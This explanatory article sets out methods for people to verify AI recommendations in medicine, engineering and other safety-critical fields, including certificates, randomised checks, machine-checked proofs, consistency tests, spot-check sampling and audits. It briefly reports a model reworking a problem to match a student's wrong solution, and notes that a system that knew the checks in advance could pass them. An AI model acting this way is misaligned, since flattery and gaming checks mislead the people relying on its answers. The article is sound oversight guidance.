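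| What the radiologists saw | Accuracy of the model alone | Radiologists' gain over working without AI | How often they followed the model when its diagnosis and explanation were both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points | 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

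Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant, and it was 7.2 points larger than the gain from a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors.

The last column of the table only partly supports that conclusion. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed far fewer wrong diagnoses than those who saw a list of five, but about as many as those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The two similar rates, 30% and 31%, are each based on at most five wrong diagnoses, so a modest benefit from seeing the reasoning is still possible.

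Part of the gain probably came from better advice, because the model was more accurate when it reasoned step by step. The gain remained after the researchers adjusted for this statistically. But when they considered only cases where the advice was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, they found no significant benefit from the reasoning. The radiologists also followed correct diagnoses about as often when the reasoning contained an error (94%) as when it did not (91%), which suggests that many of them were not using the steps to check the diagnosis.

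The model alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so by Fok and Weld's standard the reasoning did not succeed here either. This newer result is consistent with the argument that a reviewer needs something to verify, though the experiment did not compare reasoning with evidence the radiologists could have checked.

The result for the list of five is more surprising, because alternatives ought to encourage doubt. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so physicians stop considering diagnoses not on it. A physician who wants alternatives would probably do better to write some down before opening the system's list.

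### How a certificate works

A certificate is extra output that lets a reviewer confirm an answer far more cheaply than finding it. The path through the maze is a certificate, and so are the factors 83 and 97 for the claim that 8,051 is not a prime number. Checking one takes three steps:

1. The system gives its answer together with the certificate.
2. A person or a small, well-tested program compares the certificate with the original problem, using nothing else from the system.
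3. If the certificate passes, the answer is correct for the problem as stated. If it fails, the answer is unconfirmed but may still be right.

Checking an answer can take far less work than finding it. One example is colouring a network of points joined by lines, using three colours, so that no line joins two points of the same colour. No known method does this quickly for every large network, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking once at each line.

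The reviewer needs to trust only the checker, which is usually much simpler than the system that found the answer. An error in that system can make a check fail, but "it cannot make a false statement pass", as Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) write in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, a paper on checking AI-produced research.

### Checking a calculation with random numbers

A reviewer can test some answers directly, without a certificate. In 1977, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to do this for matrix multiplication, a basic operation in engineering software. A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. To multiply a matrix by a list of numbers, one multiplies each entry in a row by the matching entry in the list, adds up the results, and repeats this for every row.

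Suppose a system reports that the product of two square matrices, *A* and *B*, is *C*. The reviewer's software then does the following:

1. It chooses a random list *r* of zeros and ones, with one entry for each column.
2. It multiplies *B* by *r*, and then *A* by the result.
3. It multiplies *C* by *r*.
4. If the results of steps 2 and 3 differ, *C* is wrong. If they match, the software repeats the test with a new random list.

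For example, let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have the rows (2, 0) and (1, 5). The correct product has the rows (4, 10) and (10, 20). The system reports (4, 10) and (10, 21), so one entry is wrong. With two columns there are only four possible lists:

| *r* | *B* times *r* | *A* times that result | *C* times *r* | Does the test expose the error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
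| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | No |
| (0, 1) | (0, 5) | (10, 20) | (10, 21) | Yes |
| (1, 1) | (2, 6) | (14, 30) | (14, 31) | Yes |

Half of the lists expose this error, and at least half would expose an error in any wrong product. All the possible lists can be sorted into pairs that differ only in their second number. If *C* has a wrong entry in its second column, changing that number from 0 to 1 adds the correct column to the result of step 2 and the wrong column to the result of step 3. The two results therefore cannot match for both lists in a pair, so at least one list exposes the error. The same argument works for any column.

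The probability that a round misses a wrong product is therefore at most 1/2, and the probability that *k* independent rounds all miss it is at most (1/2)^*k*. After 20 rounds this is less than one in a million. With whole numbers, a correct product always passes, so there are no false alarms. Computers round decimals, so the software has to allow small differences and may miss small errors.

Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns by the ordinary method takes about a billion multiplications. One round of the test takes about three million, so 20 rounds take about 6% as many. The test saves more work on larger matrices and none on the tiny ones above.

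Unlike a measured catch rate, Freivalds' bound holds for every possible error in the product, but only if the software chooses the lists at random after the system has fixed its answer. If the system had access to the lists in advance, it could produce a wrong product that passes.

Few safety-critical recommendations are matrix products, and sampling the steps of a long argument usually gives a weaker guarantee. Even for a matrix product, the guarantee covers only the multiplication. If *A* holds another patient's data, the result will still pass every round as long as it was multiplied correctly.

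### A passed check may answer the wrong question

Eigner and colleagues describe this problem in general terms. Every check involves a claim, stated in words, and an artefact, which is the formula, script or simulation that the software runs. The software gives a verdict on the artefact. A well-tested tool makes that verdict reliable, but it can't show that the artefact matches the claim.

One example is the claim that the largest value of *x* times *e*^(−*x*), when *x* is zero or more, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/*e*, or about 0.3679. Two mathematical tools proved the claim when it meant "0.37 after rounding" and refuted it when it meant "exactly 0.37". Both verdicts are correct, and only the person who made the claim can say which meaning they intended.

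The wrong margins in the study by Court and colleagues caused the same problem in radiotherapy, because the dose test gave an accurate result for a region that was too small.

Eigner and colleagues propose writing down the claim before running any check, so that nobody can replace it with an easier one. Someone then writes down literally what the software tested and compares that with the claim. For example, the physicist's claim might be that the spinal cord stays below its dose limit. The software may have tested whether "the highest dose inside the outline labelled *cord*, on the scan of 3 March, is below the number in the limits table". This description gives her three things to check without making a plan: whether the outline covers the whole cord, whether the scan is the latest one and whether the limit is right for this patient.

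The operator can also change an input that should affect the result and run the check again. If the physicist enters an absurdly low limit for the cord and the plan still passes, the software is not using the limit. Eigner and colleagues have not measured how many mismatches their method catches or how long it takes. They demonstrated only the automatic part, on two short mathematical claims. They also warn that an AI system that writes several artefacts from one claim may misread that claim in the same way each time.

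### A passage or a finding to look at

When a recommendation is based on published guidance, the reviewer can ask for the exact passage and its location. The reviewer should then open the document, because a language model may misquote a passage or invent one. Even if the quotation is accurate, the reviewer must still judge whether the source is trustworthy and current, and whether the passage applies to this case. Suppose a guideline recommends 10 mg of a drug for adults, and the next paragraph halves the dose for people with kidney disease. A system can quote the first paragraph accurately and still recommend a dangerous dose for a patient with kidney disease, so the reviewer needs to read the text around the quotation.

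For a recommendation based on medical images, the reviewer can ask the system for a specific finding and its location, such as "a 9 mm nodule in the upper lobe of the right lung, on image 112". A radiologist can then go straight to image 112, but she must still decide whether the spot is a nodule or a blood vessel in cross-section, whether it justifies the recommendation, and what the system may have missed elsewhere. A doctor without training in radiology can confirm little more than that something is visible on the correct side.

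A coloured map of the areas that influenced the system is less useful than a named finding, because it doesn't show what the system found there. Two of the comparisons on Fok and Weld's list included such maps, and neither led to complementary performance. An all-clear cannot come with a named finding, because the system has found nothing to name.

### A simulation of the proposed action

When an AI system recommends an action, software can often simulate the result before anyone carries it out. Electricity grid controllers, for example, already use conventional programs for this. A power-flow calculation uses the demand, generation and connections in the network to work out the voltage at each point and the power on each line. The controller can then judge whether the network would be safe after a recommended switching action, without knowing why the AI system recommended it.

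Suppose three identical power lines run in parallel to a city that needs 300 megawatts. Each line carries 100 megawatts and can safely carry 160. An AI system recommends disconnecting one of them for maintenance.

| Situation | Load on each remaining line | Within the limit of 160? |
|---|---|---|
| All three lines in service | 100 megawatts | Yes |
| One line disconnected, as recommended | 150 megawatts | Yes |
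| One line disconnected and a second one fails | 300 megawatts | No |

A controller who simulated only the recommended action would approve it. Simulating the failure of one more line as well would show the last line overloading, which could black out the city. Controllers routinely require a network to survive the loss of any one component, so this is a good reason to delay the work until demand is lower.

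Eigner and colleagues note that a simulation solves the model in the software, and someone else has to establish that the model and its settings are right. The controller must judge whether the program shows every switch in its true position, whether the demand forecast is reasonable and whether the program relies on the same sensors as the AI system. Choosing what to simulate also takes judgement, because a power-flow calculation describes a steady state and will not reveal dangerous swings in the seconds after a switch opens.

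The second dose calculation in radiotherapy is also a simulation, and the physicist can use it to test a change as well as a finished plan. But in much of medicine, no simulator can predict how an individual patient will respond to a drug, so the doctor must rely on other checks.

### A machine-checked proof

Mathematical proof is the strongest form of evidence discussed here. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated axioms and earlier results. An engineer who has to approve control software written by an AI system could ask for a Lean proof that the software never opens two particular valves at the same time. If Lean accepts the proof, the engineer does not have to follow its steps.

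The engineer does have to read the statement that Lean checked. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show how a translation into Lean can depart from the original. They gave GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's most capable models, a true statement with a faulty proof and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The statement was that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because at *x* = 0 the expression equals 1 but the product equals −1. The model found the correct factors and returned a valid proof, so Lean's check showed that the statement was true but not that the original argument was sound.

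A more serious example comes from OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One lemma in the written paper limits the size of a function's first *m* derivatives by using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean version needs *m* + 5, so it proves something slightly weaker. Bastounis and colleagues argue that readers therefore cannot assume Lean has checked each intermediate result in the paper, though they do not say that the written proof is wrong. They also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in a mathematical text, so nobody can fully automate the comparison between a written proof and its Lean version.

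A proof that takes an unexpected route is usually harmless to the engineer, because the valves are just as safe, but a weaker statement is dangerous. The Lean version might say that the two valves never open together "provided that each command finishes before the next one arrives". If commands can overlap in the real plant, the proof is valid but does not cover the situation that worries her. She also has to judge whether the valves respond to the software's commands, since a proof about commands does not rule out a valve that sticks open.

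## Testing whether the system's answers are consistent

Most recommendations come without a proof or other certificate, but a reviewer can still test whether the system's answers are consistent. A consistency test asks the system related questions whose correct answers must stand in a known relation, then checks whether its answers do. Suppose a navigation program gives 34 km as the shortest route from a depot to a hospital and 31 km for the return journey, on roads that all run both ways. The two distances should be equal, so the reviewer can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the true distance.

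### Testing a program without the right answer

Software testers usually compare a program's output with the answer from an oracle, a source they know to be correct. In a 1982 article, *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*, the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker pointed out that many programs have no practical oracle, often because people wrote them to find answers they could not get otherwise.

In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed taking an input that a program has already handled, changing it in a way that should have a known effect on the correct answer, and running the program again. The rule that links the two correct answers is called a metamorphic relation. For example, if a program finds the shortest route through a network, reversing the start and end should leave the distance the same. The shortest distances from the start to a point on the route and from that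 point to the end should also add up to the original distance. Chen and colleagues planted a one-line fault in such a program and showed that these extra runs could expose it. However, a program that doubled every distance would pass both tests.

Chen and colleagues intended the method for software in daily use as well as in development, but warned that tests on live software must not alter its database. A doctor who wants to see what the system recommends at a different potassium level should therefore change a copy of the record, because another doctor might treat the patient based on a made-up value in the original.

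### Six tests on one recommendation

In a hypothetical example, an AI system monitoring a cooling pump at a chemical plant estimates a 12% chance that the pump's bearing will fail within 30 days. It recommends running the pump until a planned shutdown at the end of that period. The engineer who must approve this cannot repeat the analysis, so she spends a few minutes questioning a test copy of the system, changing one thing at a time.

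| Test | What the engineer does | What correct answers must do | New answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again | Repeats the question twice in new sessions | Stay at about 12% | 11% and 13% | Pass |
| Reword | Writes "vibration is 6 mm/s, up from 4" instead of "vibration rose from 4 to 6 mm/s" | Stay at about 12% | 12% | Pass |
| Reverse the question | Asks for the chance that the bearing lasts 30 days | Be about 88% | 87% | Pass |
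| Change an irrelevant detail | Changes the name of the technician who took the readings | Stay at about 12% | 12% | Pass |
| Change a relevant detail | Raises the bearing temperature from 70°C to 90°C | Not fall below 12% | 7% | Fail |
| Add up probabilities | Asks separately about days 1–10 and days 11–30 | Add up to about 12% | 4% and 8% | Pass |

The engineer changed the technician's name rather than the pump's number because the system might use the number to look up the pump's maintenance history. A detail that looks irrelevant to a person may be an important input to the system.

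She opened a new session each time because a language model may simply repeat an earlier answer that is still in its context. Asking "are you sure?" in the same session carries the opposite risk, that the model may change its answer just because it was questioned. Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, surveyed 63 engineering students, and about 30% of their comments on verifying answers described going back to the same model. One student noticed that the model would rework a problem to match the student's own solution, even when that solution was wrong.

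### What a contradiction proves

The fifth test shows that the system is wrong somewhere, provided that a hotter bearing is never safer when everything else is equal. The engineer has to be sure of this. A newly greased bearing can run hot for a while, so a system with no record of the last greasing may have some reason to treat heat as a good sign. Reversing the question and summing the probabilities are safer tests for a reviewer who knows little about pumps, because they depend only on logic.

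Even if the relation is sound, the test does not show which answer is wrong, and the mistake may be the 7% rather than the 12%. But the engineer now knows that the system may be handling temperature badly, and temperature is an input to today's recommendation. She has good reason to have someone inspect the bearing before she relies on the 12%.

Averaging two contradictory answers removes the contradiction but not necessarily the error. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that puts a candidate's chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote at 40%, and by at least 5% at 50%. These answers can't both be right, because every win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, changing both answers to 45% brings each closer to the truth. If the true chances are 40% and 30%, the same change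 makes the first answer wrong when it had been correct.

Yuan and colleagues then compared several remedies on 1,587 forecasting questions, using a forecaster built on GPT-5.1. One remedy removed every contradiction they measured but increased the forecasting error by 4%. Averaging ten runs of the same question reduced the error by 6.6% but left many contradictions in place. A model trained to read the reasoning behind all the related forecasts reduced the error the most, by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the reduction was only 2.7%. An operator might similarly learn more by comparing the reasons for two conflicting answers than by averaging them, though the experiment did not test people reviewing safety-critical decisions.

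### Contradictions in strong systems

A system can be better than any person at a task and still give inconsistent answers. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) showed this with Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far above human level. The program scores a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. In positions with no pawns and no castling, rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game, so the score should not change. Across 200,000 such positions, it changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. An operator who tried two or three variations would almost certainly not have seen a change this large.

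Fluri and colleagues found many more contradictions in language models, though the models they tested are now old. The table shows the share of tests in which GPT-4's forecasts strongly contradicted each other.

| Test | Strong conflicts |
|---|---|
| An event and its opposite should add up to 100% | 10.9% |
| Rewording should not change the forecast | 12.5% |
| Some quantities, such as the number of people who have climbed Everest, can only rise over time | 16.0% |
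| Conditional probabilities should obey Bayes' rule | 58.8% |

When the researchers told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, conflicts on the first test fell to 2.9%, but conflicts after rewording rose to 17.3%. A system that passes one kind of consistency test may therefore fail another.

In one of their legal experiments, a model predicted whether a court case involved a human rights violation. Rewording a fact chosen at random seldom changed its decision, but rewording the fact to which the model gave most weight reversed half of its "no violation" decisions. An operator with time for only one rewording should probably reword the fact that seems to matter most. In another experiment, for 78 of 1,560 defendants, GPT-3.5-turbo refused bail but granted it after the researchers made the defendant's criminal record worse.

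The best models of late 2026 are much more reliable, but not perfectly reliable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for most people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues calculated that if these five models answered each variant in a group four times, they would get all 16 answers right for 86% of groups on average.

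Some of that drop is arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors fall at random, it will get 16 answers right in a row with probability 0.97^16, or 61%. If it always gets the same questions wrong, repetition makes no difference and only the four variants count, which gives 0.97^4, or 89%. The measured 86% is much closer to 89%, so the best models mostly made the same errors each time on this test. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that some earlier model had failed, so these models should err less often on everyday questions.

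### Errors that survive repetition

A stable error is one that a system repeats whenever someone asks the same question. *Position* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that if a model has learned an error consistently in training, it will repeat that error in every new answer. The results of Kelly and colleagues imply that models differ greatly in how consistently they repeat their errors. The table shows what would happen if an operator asked each question four times.

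| Model | All four answers right | Some right, some wrong | All four answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.5% | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 93.8% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 52.6% | 31.0% | 16.4% |

Asking the same question again would often expose errors by the small Flash-Lite model. It would help much less with GPT-6.2 Astra, the most accurate of the 18 models, which usually got a question right every time or wrong every time. Even when all four answers to a question are wrong, they may differ from one another, so repetition could reveal a few more errors than the middle column shows.

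Repetition can be even less useful on medical questions. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) reports three runs of 1,273 questions. One model, JEV, got about 149 wrong in its first run, but its answer varied between runs on only 24 questions. A reviewer who flagged every change would have caught at most 24 of those errors, or about 16%. Another model, Luna Decisions, was right 89% of the time and never changed an answer, so the reviewer would have caught none of its errors.

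Asking a variant of a question can expose errors that repeating the question does not. Kelly and colleagues tested models on groups of four variants. For the 12 best models, in between 61% and 85% of the groups with any failure, the model failed on only one variant and answered the other three correctly every time. If an operator asks the variant that the model fails on, a close variant will probably get a correct answer, and the two answers may visibly conflict. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, so asking a different model that question would often have produced another wrong answer.

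Rewording the question is a less dependable check on its own. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) tested Gemma 2, a small model, on 200 medical questions, each asked in five styles of prompt. On 77 of the questions, the model chose the same wrong option all five times.

Suppose the developers fix the pump system's temperature fault, and the system then passes all six tests. It gives a 4% chance that the bearing fails in the first ten days, an 8% chance that it fails in the next 20, and an 88% chance that it lasts. The true chances might be 15%, 25% and 60%, because the system learned from pumps with a sturdier bearing. Both sets of figures add up to 100%, and in both the chance of failure can rise with temperature. The tests only compare the system's answers with each other, so they cannot show that all the answers are too optimistic. Even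 a useless system can pass some of the tests. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) points out that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question will never contradict itself when a question is reworded or replaced with its opposite.

### How well disagreement predicts error

Disagreement between repeated answers is a real but weak sign of error. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) measured it in two models on trivia questions, using three extra answers to each question. Disagreement distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUC of 0.77 for one model and 0.79 for the other, where guessing would give 0.5. But for four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight, all three extra answers repeated the error. These counts are tiny, but they suggest that repeating the question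 misses a substantial share of errors.

Suppose that 10% of a system's recommendations are wrong and that, when asked the same question repeatedly, it repeats 45% of the wrong ones and 90% of the right ones every time. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 45 wrong ones and 810 right ones will stay the same, so a recommendation that never changes still has about a 5% chance of being wrong (45 ÷ 855), half the original risk. The other 145 will vary, and 55 of them (38%) are wrong. A reviewer therefore has good reason to look further when a recommendation changes, although most of those that change are correct.

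On hard questions, agreement among a system's answers can be much weaker evidence that they are correct. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found a positive correlation between agreement and accuracy in every combination of model and test, but it was never strong, always falling below 0.6. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), citing Ding's work, reports that GPT-4.1, which newer models have since surpassed, was wrong 48% of the time on a set of very difficult science questions even when more than 80% of its answers agreed.

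The same paper describes a 2025 experiment that separated stable errors from the rest. The researchers drew 15 answers to each question and measured how much their meanings varied. This measure detected errors well when the wrong answers varied (AUC 0.88). When all 15 answers were wrong in the same way, the AUC fell to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors* adds that models trained to reason at length make their errors more consistently, so asking again may become less useful as such models become more common.

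Consistency across different questions may reveal more about a system as a whole. Paleka and colleagues ran ten probability tests on a range of forecasters and compared the results with the forecasters' accuracy once the outcomes were known. On one set of questions, failures on a test of conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting error. For the simpler test of whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, the correlation was 0.60 on that set and −0.36 on another. The link is partly because better models tend to be both more accurate and more consistent. These figures could help a department choose between systems, but they do not measure the chance that a particular recommendation is wrong.

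### Variation that does no harm

A difference in wording between two answers is often unimportant. *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026) found that text varied substantially between runs even on a setting meant to keep it stable. The reviewer should compare the substance of the answers, such as the drug, the dose and the side of the body. Answers that differ in substance may also both be acceptable, as with two radiotherapy plans that each meet every limit.

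Small differences in a number are usually harmless. Paleka and colleagues see no reason to discard an election forecast that gives 48% on one run and 50% on the next. But a small difference can change the recommended action. If the plant's rule is to stop any pump with a failure risk above 12.5%, and the system gives the engineer 11%, 12% and 13% on repeated runs, the first two answers mean "keep running" and the third means "stop". The estimates barely differ, but they show the engineer that the pump is close to the limit.

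For rare but dangerous events, a gap of a few percentage points can matter a great deal. Suppose a system gives a 50% chance that a valve will work and a 60% chance that it will fail, so the total is ten points too high. If it instead gives an 89% chance that the valve will work and a 1% chance that it will fail, the total is ten points too low. The second pair is more serious because its answers imply failure risks of 11% and 1%. Paleka and colleagues' measure reflects this, scoring the first pair at 0.010 and the second at 0.057. An engineer setting a tolerance for such a valve should therefore compare the two risks as a ratio, and should choose the tolerance before seeing the answers.

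## Spot-checking a sample of steps or cases

In a spot-check, a reviewer closely examines a sample of steps or cases and uses it to judge the rest. The reviewer compares the sample with evidence from outside the system, so a spot-check can expose an error that the system repeats every time, which a consistency test would miss. However, most of the work goes unexamined.

A reviewer can sample the steps behind a recommendation to check whether it is sound. A department can also sample past recommendations to estimate how often the system is wrong, and so how far to trust the next one. Finding no errors is much less reassuring in a sample of steps than in a sample of past recommendations, because a single missed wrong step can ruin a recommendation, while one wrong recommendation in a thousand may be tolerable.

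### Sampling the steps behind one recommendation

Suppose an AI system recommends returning a repaired pressure vessel to service at a chemical plant, and supports this with a 200-step calculation. The engineer has time to check 20 steps, which she picks at random. If exactly one step is wrong, her sample has a 20 in 200, or 10%, chance of including it.

If ten steps are wrong, she misses them all only if all ten are among the 180 she did not check. The chance of this is 180/200 for the first faulty step. If that one is unchecked, 179 of the other 199 steps are also unchecked, so the chance for the second is 179/199, and so on:

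chance of missing all ten = 180/200 × 179/199 × … × 171/191 = 0.34

She therefore has a 66% chance of finding at least one fault. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of faults, and for an engineer with time to check half the steps.

| Faulty steps among the 200 | Chance of finding at least one by checking 20 | Chance of finding at least one by checking 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
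| 2 | 19% | 75% |
| 5 | 41% | 97% |
| 10 | 66% | 99.9% |

Random spot-checks are good at finding common faults, such as repeated confusion of two units, but they usually miss a single decisive one. To have a 95% chance of finding one faulty step among the 200, the engineer would have to check 190 of them, which is close to redoing the analysis.

These figures also assume that she recognises every fault she looks at. If she recognises only 60% of them, her chance of finding a single fault falls to 6%, and her chance of finding at least one of ten falls to about 47%.

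A clean sample should change an operator's mind very little about whether the analysis contains a single fault. If she thought beforehand that there was a 20% chance of one faulty step, 20 clean checks would lower that chance only to about 18%, even if she never overlooks a fault.

### Choosing the steps that matter most

The engineer will usually do better to check the steps that the conclusion depends on most. She can find them by working backwards from the conclusion and asking how wrong each figure would have to be to reverse it.

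The stress in the wall of a thin cylindrical vessel is roughly the pressure times the radius, divided by the wall thickness. If the pressure is 2 megapascals, the radius is 1,000 mm and the wall is 20 mm thick, the stress is 100 megapascals, which is below the limit of 120. The conclusion would reverse if the wall were thinner than 16.7 mm, and corrosion could plausibly have removed that much metal. The engineer should therefore trace the 20 mm figure back to the inspector's measurement, and ask when and where on the vessel the inspector took it. An estimate of the paint's weight, by contrast, could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing the conclusion.

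She should also check any figure that many later steps use, and any assumption that no record supports. Ordinary software can recheck the arithmetic in all 200 steps, which leaves her more time for these checks. It is still worth adding a few randomly chosen steps, because she may be wrong about which steps matter. The percentages in the table apply only to the randomly chosen steps.

Neither method will find a step that the system left out. If the plant heats and cools the vessel every day, the metal may crack at a stress well below the limit, and a calculation that ignores this can be correct in all 200 steps. The engineer can guard against omissions by listing the ways the vessel could fail before she reads the calculation.

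### How auditors test an estimate they did not make

Financial auditors have long had to judge figures that they did not produce and cannot look up. A bank's accounts, for example, include its managers' estimate of how much it will lose on unpaid loans. The international standard for auditing such estimates is ISA 540 (Revised), set by the IAASB. The board's summary, *ISA 540 Flowchart Three Testing Approaches*, lists three approaches, and each has a rough equivalent for the pressure vessel.

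| Approach in ISA 540 | Example for loan losses | Example for the pressure vessel |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain evidence from events up to the date of the auditor's report | See which borrowers have paid since the end of the year | See whether the vessel held its pressure in a test after the repair |
| Test how the managers made the estimate, including the method, significant assumptions and data | Compare the assumed default rate with the bank's records | Compare the assumed wall thickness with the inspector's measurements |
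| Develop the auditor's own estimate or range | Estimate the losses from those of earlier years | Calculate a rough range for the stress |

An auditor who uses a range needs evidence that the figures at both ends are reasonable, according to the Malta Institute of Accountants' *ISA 540 Revised auditing accounting estimates and disclosures* (2020). The same requirement is useful for gross-error checks. An engineer who accepts any stress between 20 and 200 megapascals has tested almost nothing, and she would notice this if she had to justify both ends. The institute's examples of detailed tests include examining contracts to confirm an assumption and recalculating the figures.

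IFAC's *ISA 540 (Revised)* also directs auditors to focus on the estimates most at risk of serious misstatement, judged partly by how uncertain, complex and subjective they are. A reviewer with one hour to check ten AI recommendations could divide the time in the same way, while also considering how much harm an error in each could do.

Auditors must also consider whether the managers' judgements show signs of bias. The same check suits AI recommendations particularly well, because a series of choices can each be defensible but all lean the same way. If a calculation multiplies four assumed values, each 10% more favourable than the best estimate, the result is 46% too favourable (1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.46). A reviewer who examined the assumptions separately might pass every one, so it is better to put them side by side and ask whether any errs towards caution.

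The comparison is limited because auditors can question the managers who made the estimate and usually have weeks to do it. ISA 540 also prescribes procedures without establishing what share of bad estimates they catch.

### What a clean record is worth

A department that samples past recommendations may find no errors at all, which does not mean that the system makes none. The rule of three gives an upper limit for the error rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* random cases contain no errors is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

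(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3, very nearly. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If an operator checks 300 randomly chosen cases and finds no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. If the rate were higher, fewer than one such sample in twenty would contain no errors. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this calculation to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients.

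The rule assumes that the reviewer would have noticed any error in the sample. If the reviewer catches only a fraction *c* of errors, the rate of detected errors is *cp*, and the limit becomes 3/(*cn*). For example, if a reviewer with a 60% catch rate finds no errors in 300 cases, the limit is about 1.7% (3 ÷ 180). To use this formula, the department needs to measure the catch rate, which it can do by planting known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the cases.

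A sample that contains an error is still useful. With a perfect checker, one error in 300 cases raises the limit to about 1.6%, and two raise it to about 2.1%. A department must not discard a sample with an error and start again, because even a poor system will eventually produce 300 clean cases in a row.

Confirming a very low error rate takes an impractically large sample. To show that a system is wrong less than once in 10,000 cases, a department would need to check about 30,000 cases and find no errors. A low overall rate can also hide a high rate in a small group. If only 30 of the 300 patients were children, finding no errors is still compatible with an error rate of almost 10% in children.

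Treating the upper limit as a best guess can distort a decision. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that a deliberately cautious figure may backfire in later calculations, and recommends using all the available information about the likely rate. Someone who began by treating every possible error rate as equally likely would expect a rate of about 0.3% after 300 clean cases (1 ÷ 302). A hospital that entered the upper limit of 1% instead into a cost-benefit comparison might reject a system that would have helped its patients. But the 0.3% depends on the starting assumption, and assumptions that all seem neutral can lead to conflicting advice.

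### Drawing the sample

The sample must be random because the cases that are easiest to check are rarely typical. If a radiotherapy department reviewed only short plans, it would mostly learn about simple treatments. Cases that drew a complaint are worth investigating, but judging the system by them would make it look worse than it is.

The department should draw the sample after the work is final. Anyone who knew in advance which cases a reviewer would examine could take more care with those cases or correct them before the review. American election officials avoid this by choosing which ballots to audit after the vote. In Georgia, a week after the November 2026 election, state employees rolled 20 ten-sided dice to produce the random number that began the audit, according to WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026).

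Finally, the cases should come from the department's current conditions. After a software update, a new scanner or a change in the patient population, the department can still use the old sample as background, but it should restart the count of clean cases.

### Confirming an election without a full recount

A risk-limiting audit uses a random sample of paper ballots to test whether the reported winner of an election won. The vote-counting software is conventional, not AI, but like an operator reviewing an AI recommendation, election officials must approve a result that would take a lot of work to reproduce. Lindeman and Stark (2012) explain the method in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*. Officials first set a risk limit, which is the largest chance that the audit will end without a full hand count if the reported winner lost.

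Suppose the software reports that a candidate won 60% of the valid votes, and the risk limit is 10%. The officials then do the following:

1. They start with a score of 1.
2. They draw a ballot at random and read it by hand.
3. If it shows a valid vote for the reported winner, they multiply the score by 1.18. If it shows a valid vote for anyone else, they multiply the score by 0.82.
4. If the score is above 9.9, they stop and accept the result. If it is below 0.011, they count every ballot by hand. Otherwise they draw another ballot.

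The multipliers come from comparing two cases. In the first, the candidate has 59% of the vote, one point below the reported share to allow for small mistakes. In the second, the candidate has exactly half. A vote for the candidate is 1.18 times as likely in the first case as in the second (0.59 ÷ 0.50), and a vote for someone else is 0.82 times as likely (0.41 ÷ 0.50).

The rule works for the same reason that a gambler cannot expect to profit from a fair game. If the candidate had half the votes, the score would be equally likely to be multiplied by 1.18 or 0.82, so on average it would stay the same. A gambler who starts a fair game with $1 has at most about a one in ten chance of reaching $9.90, since a better chance would mean an average profit. If the candidate had less than half the votes, the chance would be lower.

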